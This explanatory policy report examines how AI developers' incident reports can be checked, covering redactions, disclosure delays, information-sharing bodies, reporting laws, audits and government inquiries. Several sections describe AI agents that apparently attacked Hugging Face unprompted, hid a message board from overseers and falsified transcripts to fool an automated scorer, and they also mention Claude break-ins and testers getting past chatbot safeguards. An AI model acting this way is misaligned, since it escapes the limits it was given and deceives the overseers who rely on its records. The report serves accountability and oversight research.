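In her testimony, Joyce usefully separated what Google had seen from what it suspected. She said Google had confirmed one case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day and had inferred that governments were doing the same. She also said Google had worked with the maker of the affected software to fix the flaw before criminals could use it widely. That company could confirm part of the account, but she did not name it.

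These documents differ too much to show whether OpenAI, Google or Microsoft has become more open since late 2025. None of the four companies published a complete transcript in them. Withholding complete transcripts is probably right in misuse cases, given what they can contain, but it is harder to justify for an agent incident, where the developer wrote the instructions and the victim has already come forward.

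### Security reasons and commercial reasons

One way to judge a refusal to publish is to ask whether the information would help an attacker or only a competitor. OpenAI's redactions to the METR report can be judged this way because METR recorded the reason for several of them. OpenAI limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, removed some figures about the size of the transcripts, and removed part of one agent's name, which METR replaced with the word "big". The reason in each case was intellectual property.

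It is hard to see how an attacker could use any of this. But OpenAI allowed METR to explain how the agents built their message board out of folders in a software store, and how they made their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. Those passages are much more useful to someone who wants to imitate the attack. OpenAI may have judged them safe to publish because it had fixed the weaknesses, but its own explanation implies that it made the redactions mainly for commercial reasons.

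The best argument for protecting chains of thought is that other companies can use a model's text to copy it through distillation, which means training their own model on the output of a better one. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In written testimony for the same hearing as Joyce's, he argued that distillation passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards. If he is right, protecting chains of thought is partly a matter of security.

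But Meserole was worried about copying on an industrial scale, and nobody could train a competitive model on the short excerpts in METR's private report. OpenAI could reasonably have removed any excerpt that revealed something valuable about its methods. A fixed limit of 30 excerpts is harder to defend, because it excludes further excerpts even if they are harmless.

Because these redactions hide the length of the transcripts, readers can't estimate how much work each agent did on one set of instructions, which is relevant to how autonomous the agents were. The paraphrases are also only as accurate as METR's understanding of the originals. METR marked places where it was unsure what an agent had meant, and another reader might have understood the original better.

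Companies are entitled to keep trade secrets, but a claim whose evidence is redacted for commercial reasons is no better supported than a claim with no evidence. Security is a good reason to withhold jailbreaks that still work, unfixed flaws, detection rules and victims' data. It usually doesn't justify withholding the server addresses from an attack that ended a year ago, unless the police or another investigator still needs them kept secret.

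### Steps between secrecy and publication

The simplest compromise is to publish later. Security researchers have long done this with software flaws. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of flaws, helped companies fix them and then published an advisory, which gives companies time to act without letting them suppress a finding forever.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for jailbreaks. Researchers who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even problems that the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that such agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. They have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave's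 organisation tests models for developers. But Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks supports their case, because it allows researchers to publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company.

A developer could apply the same idea to an attack by announcing the date it will release the indicators it is withholding. Readers would have to wait, but they would notice if the developer missed the date.

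Another compromise is to publish a sample and give the rest to selected people. Anthropic did this with the 70 fake news sites and said the full list was available separately. A researcher who obtains it can check whether the sample is typical, which the public can't do. Paraphrased or redacted excerpts from transcripts can't be checked this way unless the developer also opens the full set to an outsider.

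Most confidential sharing follows the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass something on:

- Red information is only for the people in the exchange.
- Amber information may go to others in the recipient's organisation and to clients who need it.
- Green information may circulate among security professionals but not in public.
- Clear information has no restrictions.

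In January 2025, CISA released a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI security threats (CISA, 2025). The guide uses these labels, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*.

The labels restrict who can see a claim but don't show whether it is true. If a bank finds an address from an amber list in its logs, it needs the developer's permission to publish the address or tell the public what it matched.

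### The Frontier Model Forum and the proposed sharing centre

Since March 2025, the six AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum have also had an agreement to share information with each other about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities. This can include technical indicators and details of attackers. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have used this channel successfully, but gives no examples or count of exchanges. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use it.

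Forum members can check whether the same attacker also used their models, which victims can't do. For example, OpenAI's tip about Kenya, which concerned someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban, led Anthropic to find and remove an account on its own service. Anthropic does not say whether the tip came through the Forum.

One weakness of the Forum as a source of verification, though, is that its members are the companies whose reports need checking. In slides for a workshop in May, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting and warned governments not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties. Keeping the two separate makes sense if the aim is frank exchange, since companies will share less if any message could become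 a regulatory filing, but it also means that regulators may never hear what the members tell one another.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a broader body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banks, hospitals and other industries already have such centres, whose members warn each other of attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security was to set up the new one with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber office.

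Progress on the centre has been slow. In February 2026, a CISA official described it as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A limited search up to early December 2026 found no announcement that it had opened. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was also missing from the White House's new AI task force in November.

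Some people doubt that a new centre is necessary. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, argued for using the current ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, and Meserole told Congress that building on established channels would be faster. Both run such channels, so they have an interest in seeing them used, but trust between members does take years to build.

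Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, favour a new centre that would connect AI developers with national security agencies. This would help with checking reports, because an intelligence agency may have secret evidence about who controls an attacker's servers and could test an attribution that the developer's competitors can only guess at.

The government has moved faster on software flaws. It has created a clearing house called Gold Eagle, where companies can report flaws that AI models discover (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Gold Eagle can help confirm that a flaw exists, but it is not designed to establish whether anyone used the flaw in an attack or whether a model was involved.

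### Why private sharing doesn't settle public doubts

Suppose a developer sends its indicators to 40 companies under an amber label. Three find matches that reveal intrusions they had missed, 35 find nothing, and two find evidence that the developer got the dates wrong. The sharing was worthwhile, because three companies can now remove an attacker. But the public sees only a statement in the developer's report that it shared indicators with partners, which would be the same if all 40 had found nothing.

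The recipients also have little reason to say publicly what they find. A company that finds a match may not want its customers to know, and one that finds a mistake may not want to risk losing the developer's information. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that the developer was right.

The Forum, or one of the existing centres, could fix much of this by collecting the replies and publishing, for each case, how many recipients searched their records, how many found a match and how many found something that contradicted the report. With 40 recipients, these counts would not identify a victim, and attackers and competitors would learn very little from them.

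## Do laws and audits make developers' reports checkable?

Most of the outside checks described so far depended on the developer's consent. Laws can instead require developers to report incidents to an authority, and can also empower that authority to verify the reports by obtaining logs and questioning staff. American states have so far required reporting but given authorities little power to verify the reports. The European Union has done both, although it could use its power to verify only from August 2026.

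### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, adds annual audits from 2028. All three laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They require these companies to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in nearly identical words.

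The table below compares these laws with the EU AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The deadlines are in its voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The state entries come mainly from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

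| Question | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What must a developer report? | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code |
| How soon? | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after it has reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours after it has reason to believe one occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (5 for a cybersecurity breach) |
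| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Can the authority demand the underlying records? | The act gives no such power | No, but the office can add reporting rules | Not under the reporting and audit provisions | Yes |
| What becomes public? | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2029, and redacted audit reports | No individual incident reports |
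| What can a false statement cost? | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer could report an incident to one of the states in a single paragraph, without naming the victim or attaching any logs. The report needs the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. California and New York also ask whether the company was using the model internally. The EU's Code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the model's part in it and an analysis of the causes.

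The original version of New York's AI safety law would have let the attorney general see each developer's unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text has no such clause. It requires each large developer to name a contact for the state's inquiries, but it doesn't specify what the company must hand over in reply. However, the new office can consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information", so it could ask for better evidence through its own rules.

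The public will learn very little from these reports. All three states exempt them from public-records laws, and a yearly total can't be compared with a developer's account of a particular attack. California and Illinois do let officials share reports with legislators and the federal government, so more people might notice a discrepancy.

The state laws leave misuse reports almost entirely voluntary. An espionage campaign like GTG-1002 would count as a critical safety incident only if it contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The category for models that deceive their developer would not apply, because in that campaign people deceived the model.

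The bans on false statements are also narrow. They cover materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's safety framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Overstating how much of an espionage campaign a model carried out autonomously might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. Even if it did, a $1 million penalty is small for these companies. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour. The EU could fine the same developer up to $600 million for misleading answers to its formal requests. Such answers are easier to police than a blog post.

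California's protection for whistleblowers may help verification more than its reporting form does. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company broke the act, and the company may not retaliate. Whistleblowers are among the few sources inside a developer that the developer doesn't control. But the act protects a fairly small group of staff, so an engineer who happened to see a suspicious log might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

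### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July 2026. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. The law's definition of a reportable incident has four categories, and three of them require deaths, injuries or enormous damage, which the attack didn't cause. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", but an incident must also meet all of that category's other conditions.

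| Condition | Arnold and Llerena's view in July | Evidence that METR published in August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Possible, but the agents may just have used every available means | Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, apparently to fool an automated scorer |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguably met, because the test was about hacking and not deception | The instructions warned agents that other approaches would fail the test |
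| The incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The hardest to satisfy | About 700 agents joined an attack that nobody seems to have ordered |

METR's evidence makes the first condition easier to meet than it looked in July, but a company could still argue that a test's scorer is not one of its "controls or monitoring". The agents' secret message board might be a better example if they were hiding it from OpenAI rather than simply using what they found.

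The third condition is still the most doubtful because of the scale of harm it requires. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of conduct. One of these is a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what the agents did. But Arnold and Llerena point out that nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited, so the attack fell far short of that scale. They add that most improvements in AI models increase the potential consequences of what agents do, so a loose reading would make almost any advance reportable.

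One could reasonably argue that the attack meets the condition, which concerns what an incident demonstrates, not how much damage it did. An uninstructed attack by hundreds of cooperating agents provides evidence about future risk that a test score can't. OpenAI also called the attack "unprecedented", which would make it harder to argue that the attack demonstrated nothing new. But under the current wording, a developer could easily decide in good faith that it doesn't have to report, so Arnold and Llerena were right to doubt that the law covers such events reliably.

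A more basic flaw is that regulators may need the evidence before they can tell whether the company had to report. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so if the 15 days began then, a report was due by 4 August. The METR investigators learned about the falsified transcripts only during their visit on 15–16 August. California officials, who had no transcripts and no right under SB 53 to request them, could hardly have challenged a decision not to report. Readers can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report either, because such reports are exempt from public-records law.

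In this case the company spoke publicly on 21 July, sooner than any of the three states' deadlines would have required. The 84-day delay in the Medicare case better illustrates the limits of a deadline, because one that runs from discovery doesn't start until someone looks at the logs. The 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois are slightly stricter, because the time starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if no manager has formally declared one.

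Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as cybersecurity, or that expose safety and security failures. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, because officials often can't know which details they need until afterwards. Their proposal would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack and probably many minor incidents too, so they suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the emergency is over.

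EU law also has a gap, because the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, and OpenAI never planned to release the internal model that most of the agents ran on. OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't cover most of the attack, though this would be harder to argue about the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their developers began on 2 August 2026, 20 days after the attack ended.

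### What could an auditor check?

An auditor can examine evidence that a developer can't safely publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues give the most detailed plan for this in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

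| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice; proposed as the minimum |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | Proposed as the next goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
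| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors get more access at higher levels. This can include the model's internals, the training process, governance records, interviews with staff and records of how the company allocates its computing power. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or that an AI model should summarize it for the auditors.

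Even a low-level audit of a report about an attack could be useful, for example to find out what Anthropic counted to get "80 to 90%". Auditors would need much more access, including to records of computing power, to establish that Anthropic had supplied every GTG-1002 transcript. METR could not provide the assurance of an AAL-4 audit when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, because all the transcripts it used came from OpenAI.

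Brundage and colleagues want audits after serious incidents, in addition to regular audits. An annual audit may come long after staff have forgotten the details and automatic systems have deleted the logs.

Illinois is the first state to require audits. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year and grant access to "all materials reasonably necessary". The auditor must describe the evidence and methods, list conflicts of interest and sign the report. The report must also explain each deviation from the act and recommend improvements, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

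However, the audit covers the section of the act on safety frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. The auditor has to check whether the developer has and follows a procedure for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. The audit section does not explicitly require the auditor to compare an incident report with the transcripts. A conscientious auditor might do so anyway, because the same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

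The state also sees less than the auditor. The company sends officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and it may still redact the report if they ask for access. The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, although it doesn't require a company to hand one over. The attorney general might get one in a lawsuit.

Companies must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format makes summaries from different companies easier to compare, but it doesn't supply the evidence behind them.

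### Proposals for other kinds of oversight

In Illinois, an auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) explain that a bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by creating licensed Independent Verification Organizations to judge whether a framework actually keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. They hope insurers will eventually rely on these judgements too.

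Both writers support the bill, but they overstate how much the public depended on developers in July when they write that people know about the hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Claude's break-ins at three organisations, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. It is also unclear whether a licensed verifier would have found Claude's break-ins. Anthropic found them by searching its old test runs, and a verifier assessing the company's framework might not have thought to ask for such a search.

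California legislators have proposed two other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would get some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. In New York, a bill for yearly outside verification of large developers was still in a Senate committee, according to Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*.

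The White House has chosen voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, leading technology executives signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. If the companies keep to it, auditors could start well before 2028. But a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, and one that exaggerates its compliance mainly risks its reputation, unless the exaggeration breaks another law.

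The White House has a separate voluntary process for reviewing models before release, and only the participating companies know its details. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the industry, objected that the public can't see either the rules or the government's evaluations. Government experts may well be checking the companies' claims carefully, but their work can't help readers judge those claims if they publish nothing.

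### Objections to mandatory checks

Cost is probably the weakest objection for the largest developers. METR used roughly $400,000 of computing credits at OpenAI, which is 0.08% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which Illinois requires an audit. That figure excludes salaries and the time of OpenAI's staff, and engineers who are containing an attack have more urgent work than answering an auditor. Their workload is a good reason for the two-stage reports that Arnold and Llerena suggest, but it doesn't justify having no report.

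Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder. Freedman and Hadfield think that much of the necessary talent already exists at METR, other evaluators, security companies and large audit firms, but Brundage and colleagues warn that the field has to grow quickly without lowering its standards. Their worry seems justified, since three capable investigators with access to OpenAI's transcripts still needed several visits to work out what they were looking at. The shortage may be manageable under the Illinois act, because few developers are large enough to need an audit. It would be worse if every serious incident required its own investigation.

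The companies that auditors examine usually also choose and pay them. Financial auditing has the same problem. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with these safeguards:

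- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers.
- Standard contract terms stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor.
- People wait for a period before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.
- Developers can correct factual errors in a report but can't influence its conclusions.

The paper also recommends urgently seeking ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work at organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea. However, these safeguards would restrict their own employers.

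Illinois adopted only some of this. Its act bans payments that depend on the audit's result, and forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other. The act's definitions leave unclear whether a large consulting contract, like Andersen's with Enron, is a "financial interest". The audit section also has no waiting period for people who change jobs, and it lets the developer choose a different auditor every year.

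Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are sensible for model weights, but they could make it hard to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts unless the developer also provides enough computing power. Public authorities can leak secrets too, which is one reason the state laws keep incident reports confidential.

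Reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer that searches its old logs may find an event that it then has to report, while a competitor that doesn't search has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena warn about a similar effect with risk assessments and recommend minimum requirements, so that a company can't avoid a duty by skipping the work. For agent incidents, developers could be required to search all test runs in which a model could reach the internet.

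On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules, pointing to their own voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Their support for tighter rules does not necessarily mean they would accept a regulator that can read their transcripts.

### What have official inquiries produced?

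The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, can demand documents and testimony from companies, a power that the state reporting laws do not grant. It opened its investigation of AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026), one day after the White House accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

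According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, asking for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. With these documents, investigators can compare what a company told the public about an incident with what its staff wrote internally. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had taken no formal action against either company by 4 November, and a limited search up to early December found no later announcement.

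The investigation also includes METR, so the FTC might obtain the private version of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, including the excerpts that OpenAI kept out of the public version. That would help verification in this case, but developers might hesitate to invite independent investigators in future if the investigators' notes could end up with a regulator.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has already made a claim that outsiders can't check. He told Reuters in September that reviews of logs showed the systems were following instructions rather than acting on their own. METR's account is more complicated, because the agents had instructions to hack practice targets but apparently not Hugging Face. Ferguson may have had other incidents in mind, or may have meant that the agents were pursuing an assigned goal. Until the FTC publishes the evidence, his statement deserves the same caution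 as a developer's report.

Ferguson also co-chairs a federal task force that has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, Infobae writes, citing Axios. The order is broader on paper than the state laws. Its value will depend on what a report must contain and what happens to companies that don't report, neither of which is clear from the news coverage.

Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public. In its filing, it warned that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models. Anthropic is liable to investors for misleading statements in the filing, which gives it more reason to describe incidents carefully than the state reporting laws do.

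Legal power doesn't guarantee quick access to evidence. California says its subpoenas had not produced the details of OpenAI's incidents by the time it sued the company in November. The lawsuit gives the state another way to obtain records, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce them. Some of those records could become public at a trial, but a settlement could keep them private.

Legislators and the European Commission have also made inquiries. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Axios. Australia's parliament has also taken an interest, and the Commission has requested information. It is unclear how much information these inquiries have produced. A congressional committee can question witnesses in public, while the Commission can demand technical documents but must protect confidential information. EU law lets the Commission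 share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, and Arnold and Llerena would like the United States to use this provision.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested AI products itself. In the spring of 2026, its staff covertly used Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to plan attacks. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the staff bypassed each product's safeguards and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO didn't need the developers' permission or logs, so the result is independent evidence that people can misuse these models, though not evidence about any real attack.

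The GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which product gave which answer. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. The GAO replied that its methodology explained this and that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information useful for an attack. The GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. Readers therefore have much the same difficulty checking the public report as they do checking a developer's misuse report, although the GAO has less to gain from the result. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the work and is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised that one of the committee's first hearings in the new Congress will be on AI's risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure.
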